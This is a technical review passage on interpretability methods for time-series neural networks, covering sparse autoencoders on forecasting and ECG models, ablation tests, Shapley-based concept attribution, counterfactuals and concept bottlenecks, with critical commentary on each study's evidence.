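Researchers train an SAE on the activations of one layer and leave the original network unchanged. The encoder turns the activations x into a list z, with one number per dictionary entry. Each entry also has a direction in the layer, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by z, to rebuild x:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual quantity to minimise, averaged over many activations:

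loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary.

Take the earlier two-unit layer, where a peak produces (1, 0), a valley (0, 1) and a burst of noise (0.7, 0.7), so the first unit responds to both peaks and noise. Suppose a dictionary has three entries with these three directions, and the encoder computes them from the unit activations u₁ and u₂ as follows:

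peak = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

valley = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

noise = max(0, 2.5u₁ + 2.5u₂ − 2.5).

A peak then gives 1, 0, 0 and a burst of noise gives 0, 0, 1, so the first unit's two roles are split between two entries.

The penalty matters because 0.7 of a peak plus 0.7 of a valley would rebuild the noise just as accurately. The numbers in z would add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so training favours the noise entry. But if a real peak and a real valley coincide, the activations are (1, 1), and the description with the smallest sum is a burst of noise with a strength of 1.43. The description with the smallest penalty may therefore not match the patterns actually in the signal.

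The penalty also makes active entries too small. For a peak, an entry with strength z gives a loss of (1 − z)² + λz. With λ = 0.1, this loss is smallest at z = 0.95 instead of z = 1. Many SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. The BatchTopK variant applies this limit to the average over a batch, so a complicated moment can use more entries than a simple one.

Even a sparse description can be long. The SAEs in the main studies of time series use 64 entries for each measurement, or 128 for each tenth of a second on each ECG lead, so someone explaining a prediction has to pick out a few of them.

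### Eight thousand entries in a forecaster

Before researchers trained SAEs on large forecasting networks, they searched these networks for concepts chosen in advance. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) generated straight lines and regular waves, and trained linear classifiers to find the layers that separate them best. They subtracted the median activations for lines from those for waves, and added the difference to the hidden layers of two pretrained models, MOMENT and Chronos. This could push a forecast for a flat series towards a wave. The difference is much like a CAV, but the researchers used it to alter the output. The approach only covers concepts for which someone has generated examples.

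Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs on the largest of the original Chronos forecasters, with 710 million parameters. The model converts each measurement to one of 4,096 levels, processes the series with 24 encoder blocks, and produces the forecast with 24 decoder blocks. Mishra took activations from six places in the network and learned a dictionary of 8,192 entries for each.

Mishra ran the model on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden changes of level. He named each entry after the property that correlated best with its activity, if the correlation was strong enough. Only 17.2 percent of the entries received a name. The share was 59.8 percent in the last encoder block, where the most common name was "seasonality", but no more than 5.5 percent in the decoder. In encoder block 11, halfway through the encoder, 1,024 entries were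 named "upward level shift" and 45 "seasonality".

These names are easy to understand because a level shift is easy to recognise on a plot. But they come from correlations alone, and nobody checked them against real series that activate the entries. An entry that responds to any high value would also correlate with upward shifts. The 1,024 entries with the same name presumably differ in some way not captured by the name.

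### Taking entries out

Mishra also tested whether the forecasts depend on the entries. Mishra set one entry at a time to zero, decoded the others, put the result back into the network and measured the forecast error on real data from electricity transformers. The error measure, CRPS, compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened, and lower is better. All 392 removals increased the error. Mishra then removed entries cumulatively.

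| Encoder block | Entries tested | Median increase, one removed | Largest increase, one removed | Error during cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

Mishra concludes that the network uses every entry tested, but the last row suggests a different explanation. Removing any one of the 200 entries added about 2.37 to the error, yet removing all of them together made almost no difference. Each test also replaces the layer's real activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and Mishra measures the change in error against the unmodified network. If this replacement alone adds about 2.37, the individual entries in block 23 may hardly matter.

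Some entries in blocks 5 and 11 clearly matter, because removing them did far more damage than the median removal. But Mishra chose the entries by the size of their decoder vectors, not by name, so the results don't show that removing level-shift entries caused the damage. Mishra nevertheless suggests that Chronos relies on detecting sudden changes.

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) uses a better baseline, comparing each forecast with one from the same reconstruction with nothing removed. The network, PatchTST, is also a forecaster, and the dictionary has 2,048 entries for each short patch of signal. Some entries are shared by all variables, and others serve only one. For a few entries that track a simple property, such as the steepness of the signal, Liu and Xie also removed a control entry that was active about as often but tracked the property less closely. Removing the shared entries shifted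 the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For the single-variable entries, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two.

They also found that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee recognisable entries. On one dataset, the least accurate of the five SAEs they compared had the highest correlation with simple signal properties, at 0.75, while their own SAE, the most accurate, had a correlation of 0.57.

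### One entry for each diagnosis

Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026), in *CADENCE*, applied an SAE to CSFM, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of heart recordings rather than to forecast or classify. Other researchers can use CSFM's activations for their own tasks. The model cuts each lead of a ten-second ECG into 0.1-second patches. Duan and colleagues trained the SAE on about nine million patches from the last of CSFM's six layers. Of the dictionary's 8,192 entries, 1,710 are dead, meaning they almost never activate.

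For each of 16 diagnoses, they looked for the entry whose highest activation during an ECG best predicted the diagnosis, as measured by AUROC. Here, AUROC is the probability that an ECG with the diagnosis activates the entry more strongly than an ECG without it. They did the same with the layer's 768 original units. The table shows the results for seven of the diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Best entry | Best original unit |
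|---|---|---|
| Slow heartbeat (sinus bradycardia) | 0.984 | 0.957 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.979 | 0.891 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.969 | 0.797 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.954 | 0.910 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.904 | 0.805 |
| Old heart attack, underside of the heart | 0.830 | 0.642 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.684 | 0.631 |

The average over all 16 was 0.88 for the entries and 0.78 for the units. This is good evidence that the dictionary separates diagnoses better than single units do. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, because it offers more than eight times as many candidates, even excluding dead entries. A dictionary of random directions would be a useful control.

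An entry with a high AUROC is correlated with a diagnosis but doesn't necessarily represent it. The labels came from keywords in the ECG machine's automatic reports, so the entries might have matched patterns in how the software labels ECGs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same dictionary also outperformed the original units on PTB-XL, where cardiologists had made the diagnoses.

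An entry can have an excellent AUROC for a condition and still activate mostly on ECGs without it. For example, an entry with an AUROC of 0.979 for left bundle branch block could, at some threshold, flag 93 percent of the ECGs with the block and 8 percent of those without it. About 4.1 percent of the ECGs had the block, so out of 1,000 ECGs, the entry would flag 38 with the block and 77 without it. Two thirds of the flagged ECGs would not have the condition the entry was named after. The entry might instead respond to wide QRS complexes in general.

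The score for an enlarged ventricle is probably low because the condition shows mainly in the voltage, and preprocessing rescales every lead to the same spread. A classifier that used all the entries together still reached 0.875, so the information was present indirectly, distributed over many entries. A network may therefore encode a concept fairly well even when no single entry represents it.

### What a cardiologist would see

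Duan and colleagues marked on the ECG trace where individual entries were active. One entry for premature ventricular beats was active during an early, wide beat and the pause after it, but not during the normal beats around it. A cardiologist could recognise this pattern without knowing the AUROC.

The best entry for a slow heartbeat was active on the nearly flat line between beats. A single patch shows only a tenth of a second of this line, which looks much the same at any heart rate. The transformer can respond to the long gap because it has processed the whole recording. For this kind of network, patch-sized snippets can therefore hide a pattern that is obvious in a marked ten-second trace.

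Duan and colleagues also tested the effect of removing an entry. Since CSFM doesn't diagnose anything, they first trained a linear predictor on its last layer. For left bundle branch block, removing the entry that contributed most lowered the predictor's score by 0.62 on average, enough to reduce a predicted probability of 90 percent to 83 percent. Removing a random entry or an entry for atrial fibrillation had no visible effect.

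This shows how large the entry's contribution was, but the contrast was largely guaranteed. The decoder and the predictor are both linear, so removing an entry subtracts exactly its contribution. The researchers had picked the entry with the largest contribution and chosen the atrial fibrillation entry because it did not affect this predictor.

### Names from a language model

Few researchers can inspect thousands of entries one by one. Duan and colleagues had a language model describe each entry from pictures of the ECG patches that activated it most. They tested each description by having the same model use it to predict how strongly the entry would respond to other patches. Across 1,000 entries, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

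The 1,000 entries came from a pool of 2,991 that had passed several filters, so the result covers the easier part of the dictionary. One filter excluded entries that were active across many leads, because these accounted for almost all the failed descriptions in a pilot. The descriptions may also identify an entry only loosely. Two of the three entries shown in detail, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.68, were both named "aVR pre-QRS notch" (aVR is one of the twelve leads). A cardiologist could find the notch on a trace but could not tell from the name which of the two entries responds to it.

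### Time windows and hospital variables

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* makes readability part of the dictionary's design. It studies classifiers that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records, with more than 130 variables, to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than a week. The researchers tested five network designs and learned a dictionary of 1,280 entries for each.

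Every entry has weights that specify a small set of variables, and up to four time windows that specify when it is active in a given patient. The weight of hour t in a window with centre μ and width σ is

exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²).

If the centre is hour 30 and the width is 4 hours, hour 30 has a weight of 1 and hour 34 has a weight of 0.61. A clinician can therefore read an entry as something like "low blood pressure and vasopressors (drugs that raise it) around hour 30", without interpreting any curves. The inputs already have names, as they did in the records Mincu and colleagues used.

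Training also rewards dictionary entries that keep to one organ system. When the researchers removed the time windows and the grouping by organ system, a measure of how well entries kept to one system fell from 91.9 to 36.9 percent, but explanation quality, measured by deleting important inputs, barely changed. The entries' focus on single organ systems is therefore due in large part to the dictionary's design, and the network itself may not divide patients' problems by organ.

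On that deletion test, the method outperformed every attribution method on four of the five network designs. On the fifth, it scored 0.016, while the best attribution method scored 0.071. The researchers found that this network blends the variables in a way that the dictionary can't separate.

A language model named each entry from the records of the patients who activated it most. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of these names, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Plausibility is a weaker test than accuracy, because a plausible name can still misdescribe the entry. Clinicians could test accuracy by using a name to predict which new patients will activate the entry.

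A language model turned the selected entries into written explanations. For their use of clinical concepts, both clinicians and a second language model preferred these to explanations based on attribution maps. But the researchers report that the advantage was no longer clear without the entries' names, which counts against their method. A good name makes an explanation more persuasive whether or not it fits the entry. Text labels may have had a similar effect in the CRP study with 125 people.

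### Alpha waves and the size of an edit

Another way to name an entry is to remove something from the input and see whether the entry's activity changes. If filtering out alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) changes it, an analyst might call the entry an alpha entry. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, tested this reasoning on EEGs, using three pretrained models, three datasets and three depths in each model.

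Removing alpha waves had 7.33 times as large an effect on how often the entries were active as removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. But EEGs are strongest at low frequencies, so removing alpha waves also changed the signal three to eight times as much. When Cao and colleagues mixed some of the original signal back in so that both edits changed the signal equally, the ratio of their effects on the entries fell to 1.42. In 8 of the 27 combinations, removing alpha waves no longer had the larger effect.

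They also selected entries that responded strongly to the removal of alpha waves and checked them on unedited recordings. An alpha detector should be more active when alpha waves are stronger, but the average correlation between activity and alpha strength was −0.07. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other entries that were active about as often. The selected entries have some connection with alpha waves, but most don't simply detect how strong the waves are. An entry could still follow alpha waves in one part of the brain, which this test would miss.

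### Training the dictionary again

A name for a dictionary entry is of little use to other researchers if the entry disappears when they retrain the SAE. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan (2026) trained 450 SAEs on six ECG models, including CSFM, with three random seeds for each combination of layer and dictionary size. The benchmark then pairs each entry from one run with its closest counterpart from another.

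On a large hospital collection, the average similarity between paired directions was 0.29 for CSFM, the lowest of the six models (identical directions would score close to 1). But CSFM had the highest score, 0.78, for how far the directions from different runs covered the same part of the layer's space. Different runs seem to capture similar information in CSFM but divide it into different entries. In the same way, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover the same plane as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), but neither of the first pair matches either of the second.

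The SAEs in the benchmark were trained for much less time than the one in *CADENCE*, so the 0.29 figure may not apply to it. The entries for intensive-care records were more stable, with a similarity of 0.72 after full retraining, perhaps because their design leaves fewer ways to divide the information. An auditor relying on a particular entry should first check that it reappears after retraining.

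### A dictionary of inputs

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, use an SAE for a different purpose. Their encoder receives the time series itself and never sees the network's hidden layers. It rewrites the series x as a few dictionary entries, and the decoder turns these back into a series x̃. Besides accurate reconstruction and sparsity, training requires the network f to give nearly the same output for both series, by minimising

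‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖².

This works with any network that accepts inputs and returns outputs, even a commercial forecaster whose activations users can't see. Oublal and colleagues tested it on heartbeat and human-movement classifiers and on several forecasters.

The extra requirement ties the dictionary to the network because entries have to preserve whatever changes the network's output. Dropping this requirement reduced the score for finding the right parts of the signal by 28 percent on an artificial dataset. But the dictionary doesn't show how the network arrives at its output. The method could not distinguish two networks that always gave the same answers, even if one had clean hidden units and the other had thoroughly mixed ones. TimeSAE therefore explains a network's behaviour in terms of patterns in the data, and its entries are not hidden features in the sense that Chronos's or CSFM's are.

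Oublal and colleagues name entries by matching them with labelled examples, using a method based on concept activation regions. A person still has to supply the labels. A match shows that an entry can distinguish the examples, but the entry may also respond to other things.

Another problem with the heartbeat test is that it treats the QRS complex as the correct explanation and scores methods highly for highlighting it. Vielhaben and colleagues found signs that a heartbeat classifier often relied on the average level of the signal. If the classifier in this test did the same, an accurate explanation would get a lower score. Oublal and colleagues also score explanations by removing the important entries and measuring how far the output moves from f(x), rather than from f(x̃). An inaccurate reconstruction can also move the output, so, as in the tests on Chronos, part of the change may not come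 from removing those entries.

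## Concepts fixed in advance, on the signal or in the architecture

Some researchers start from quantities people already understand, such as a signal's average level or the hour of the day, rather than interpreting dictionary entries, clusters or hidden channels after the network has learned them. They either measure how the network's output depends on these quantities or train the network to represent them.

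### Dividing a prediction among six concepts

Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, split a signal into six named parts:

signal = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency).

Trend is a straight line fitted to the signal, bias is the average level, and scale is the largest swing that remains. Low frequency is the slow changes, variance is how the size of the fast changes varies over time, and high frequency is what is left.

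C-SHAP then divides the network's output among these concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. With m concepts, the value of concept i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, and f(S) is the average output when only the concepts in S keep their real values. To hide a concept, the researchers replace it with the same part of a signal from the training data, and they average over 100 such replacements. (An early version of the paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would reverse the sign of every value.)

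In one example, ten networks classified whether a person was standing, walking, sitting or lying down, using three seconds of data, or 90 measurements, from an accelerometer above the right knee. Their accuracy averaged 76 percent. Six concepts form 64 sets, so explaining one three-second window takes roughly 6,400 runs of a network.

The calculation is easier to follow with two concepts and invented numbers:

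| Concepts that keep their real values | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Bias | 0.35 |
| Scale | 0.55 |
| Bias and scale | 0.85 |

Bias adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after scale, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. Scale adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after bias, which averages 0.40. The two values sum to the whole rise of 0.60.

On the real data, bias and scale had the largest values on average. This makes sense because an accelerometer's average reading depends on the angle of the leg, and walking produces large swings in the readings. Bias describes the signal's average level, which looked like a shortcut in the heartbeat network. A high value for bias shows that the network relies on the average level, but someone who knows the task has to judge whether it should.

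In another example, networks predicted how many more cycles a simulated aircraft engine would last, with a typical error of about 21 cycles. The trend in one pressure reading mattered most. An attribution map for single time points didn't show this, because a trend spans several points.

The choice of parts affects the explanation. When Jutte and colleagues explained a knee recording with wavelets instead, most of the credit went to a component called "approximation", and the large swings no longer had a component of their own. Like filtering, masking can produce signals unlike any in the training data, such as the level of one recording combined with the movement of another.

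Shapley values always add up to the full change in output, even if the network relies on a pattern that no named concept covers. In an earlier experiment on electricity demand, Jutte and colleagues called the leftover part "other", and its contribution was large enough for them to conclude that the network used more than their named concepts captured. In the six-part version, the leftover is called "high frequency", which sounds like a definite pattern but could include anything the other five parts miss.

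### Changing a concept until the answer flips

*ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small change to a signal's concepts that would change the network's prediction. The changed signal is called a counterfactual. For one recording of walking, the network would have predicted "sit" if the signal's scale had been smaller and its bias had shifted.

ConceptCF finds such changes with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 candidates based on the most similar training example from another class. In each round it keeps the best candidates, combines some of them and alters some of their concepts. It alters single numbers, such as scale, by adding random noise, and curves, such as the low-frequency part, by replacing them with similar curves from the training data. The score favours candidates that change few concepts, stay close to the original, resemble the training data and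 produce a confident prediction of the new class. The search always finds a counterfactual, because the first round includes the example from the other class and the best candidates survive every round.

Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets, including heartbeats and the GunPoint hand movements. The table gives averages over the datasets. Lower is better in every column except confidence.

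| Method | What it changes | Share changed | Distance from original | Confidence in new answer | Increase in outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptCF | Concepts | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Wachter | Time points | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Native Guide | Stretches of signal | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| TSEvo | Locations or frequencies | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Glacier | A compressed form of the signal | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
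| Sub-SpaCE | Stretches of signal | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

ConceptCF changed the smallest share on average, but the methods measure this share in different units. Rescaling a whole signal changes one of ConceptCF's six concepts, or 17 percent, but would count as nearly 100 percent for Wachter or Glacier because it alters almost every time point. Jutte and colleagues report that ConceptCF had the smallest share on every dataset, with only TSEvo comparable on GunPoint. But their comparison table gives TSEvo a slightly smaller share on both GunPoint and Coffee. Another table gives a lower ConceptCF figure for Coffee, which would put it first on that dataset.

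Some of the changes are also easier to understand than others. "Make the movement smaller" is easy to follow, but if ConceptCF replaces the low-frequency part with a different curve, the user still has to work out how the new curve differs. On GunPoint, none of the six concepts describes the small extra lift of the hand that helps tell the classes apart. Jutte and colleagues haven't tested the explanations with users, but they recommend doing so next.

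C-SHAP and ConceptCF alter the input and observe the output without examining the hidden layers, so they explain the network's behaviour and not its internal computation. Like TimeSAE, they can't distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs.

### Training part of a layer to match a concept

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then calculates its answer from them alone. *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) applies a looser version of this idea to Autoformer, a forecasting transformer.

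They divide the middle of its three encoder layers into components. One should match the forecast of an autoregressive model, which is simply a weighted sum of past values. Another should match the hour of the day. In some versions, a third component is free to learn anything. Training minimises

loss = (1 − α) · forecast error + α · (1 − average similarity to the concepts),

with α set to 0.3. If the forecast error is 0.20 and the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, the loss is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.23.

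The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and compares which examples are close together in the component with which are close together in the concept. The hour component therefore only has to place examples from similar hours near one another, and doesn't have to contain the hour as a number. The researchers also remove the connection that would copy information past the component.

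The table shows squared forecast errors from the appendix to the 2026 version of the paper, for networks with the two named components and no free one. The components are either slices of the layer's feed-forward output or attention heads, which combine information from different times.

| Data | No bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Autoregressive model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
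| Electricity | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.585 | 3.721 | 3.966 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.208 | 0.082 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.165 | 0.174 | 0.178 | 0.034 |

The feed-forward bottleneck raised the error by 1 to 5 percent and the attention bottleneck by 3 to 37 percent. Van Sprang and colleagues describe the performance as "mostly unaffected", which is fair for the feed-forward bottleneck but understates the effect of the attention bottleneck.

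The autoregressive model had the lowest squared error on five of the six datasets. If this comparison is fair, most users would be better off with this simple model, which needs much less explaining. But its error on the weather data was about 1/43 of Autoformer's, so large a difference that the two figures may not refer to the same task.

Some components matched their concepts much better than others. In a network with a free component, trained on the electricity data, the attention head for the hour had a similarity of 0.99 to its concept. The head for the autoregressive forecast reached 0.58, not much higher than the 0.50 to 0.55 of heads in the previous layer, which had no concept to match. The free head had a similarity of 0.67 to the hour, so the hour was not represented only in its own head. The feed-forward bottleneck separated the concepts better. Its named components had similarities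 of 0.61 and 0.77 to their concepts, and its free component stayed below 0.30 for both.

van Sprang and colleagues also tested whether the hour component does what its name suggests. They gave the network timestamps that were wrong by up to 23 hours, then replaced the activations of the hour component with those for the correct times. With the feed-forward bottleneck, this brought the error close to its original level for every shift. With the attention bottleneck, it made forecasts worse when the shift was small, even though the hour head matched its concept almost perfectly. A high similarity score is therefore no guarantee that an analyst can correct the network by changing that component.

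A 2025 version, *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework*, extended the method to two more transformers and to synthetic data. A different approach uses logical formulas as concepts, such as "the temperature never stays above 80 degrees for more than ten minutes". Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, use such formulas to classify time series.

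### Concepts that keep their meaning over time

An autoregressive forecast and the hour of the day can serve as concepts for almost any time series, but experts in a particular field think in more specific terms. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, that a network's variables should correspond to those terms.

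Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine's temperature. The engineer thinks about overheating (the temperature is above a limit), thermal stress (the total exposure to heat so far) and wear. De Felice and colleagues would require the following of a network that predicts failures:

- **Present state:** Given the measurements up to time t, the network's variable Uₜ must equal the engineer's concept Cₜ with probability 1. For example, its overheating variable must be "yes" exactly when the machine is overheating.
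- **Change over time:** When the network predicts a concept's next value, the predicted variable Zₜ₊₁ must equal Cₜ₊₁ with probability 1.
- **Relationships:** The links between variables must obey rules the engineer accepts, such as that more stress never means less wear.

The requirement about change over time has no equivalent for photographs. Suppose a machine's stress is the running total of its degrees above 80 in each hour. After three hours at 90 degrees, its stress is 30. If the network's stress variable is 30 now but its prediction for the next hour is 25, the variable no longer represents stress, because a running total of this kind cannot fall. To prevent this, De Felice and colleagues propose, but don't test experimentally, a loss with separate terms for the final prediction, the present concepts and the future concepts.

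De Felice and colleagues give two main reasons for building concepts into a network rather than explaining it after training. First, most explanations describe the network's computations and leave users to translate them into their own terms, which may not be possible. Vielhaben and colleagues raise a similar objection about unreadable features, but this one applies to hidden variables as well as inputs. Second, an explanation is a separate model from the one that makes the predictions, so the patterns it identifies may not be the ones the network uses. De Felice and colleagues accept that such explanations can still help people find biases in data or suggest concepts worth building in.

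The second reason is a strong objection to methods that imitate a network with a simpler model. It is a weaker objection to experiments on the network itself, such as removing a dictionary entry and measuring the effect, though these can still go wrong. Training a network to match concepts doesn't guarantee a match either. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that perfect alignment is generally impossible to verify, and the autoregressive component in Autoformer shows that training can fall far short of it. Someone still has to examine the trained network to check whether its variables represent the concepts they are named after.

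### Information that gets past the named concepts

Like TCAV, these methods depend on people choosing the right concepts. If a concept is missing, TCAV leaves it out of the explanation, but a strict bottleneck also prevents the network from using it, unless the information gets through some other way. For example, if a new kind of bearing damage produced a pattern that engineers had never described, an unconstrained network might learn to detect it, while a strict bottleneck built from known fault frequencies might miss it.

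De Felice and colleagues note that an incomplete set of concepts can reduce accuracy. They mention a path around the bottleneck as one remedy, but this lets the network bypass the concepts, a problem known as leakage. Autoformer has such a path even without a free component, because its decoder receives the later half of the input series directly.

Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, measured how much a network relies on a path like this. Their network forecasts fine-particle pollution in Beijing. A language model proposed the concepts and wrote a rule for each. For example, a period counts as cold if its average temperature is below a certain value. The rules labelled the training data automatically. A small extra channel can carry information that the concepts don't capture, and a penalty discourages the network from using it.

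They trained the network with three penalty strengths, then measured its error, in micrograms per cubic metre, with and without the extra channel.

| Penalty on the extra channel | Error of the full network | Error using concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

With the weakest penalty, the network was nearly as accurate as the best competing method, which had an error of 12.34. But it relied heavily on the extra channel, so its concepts explained the forecast very incompletely. With the strongest penalty, the forecast depended almost entirely on the concepts, but the error was 24 percent higher than the competing method's. In this test, every method also received the future weather and the future levels of other pollutants. Without that information, the network's error was 55.59.

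Without the extra channel, the error in Jiang and colleagues' model fell steadily as they added concepts for shorter periods within the forecast. But an explanation with dozens of concepts may be as hard to take in as one with dozens of hidden channels.

Even without an extra channel, information can leak through the concepts themselves. The network represents "cold" as a probability, and both 0.7 and 0.9 mean that the period is probably cold. During training, the network could learn to use the difference between them to encode something else, such as wind strength. A user would see a sensible value for "cold" and have no reason to suspect that it also carried information about the wind. Rounding every probability to 0 or 1 would remove most of this hidden information, but also legitimate information about how cold the period was.
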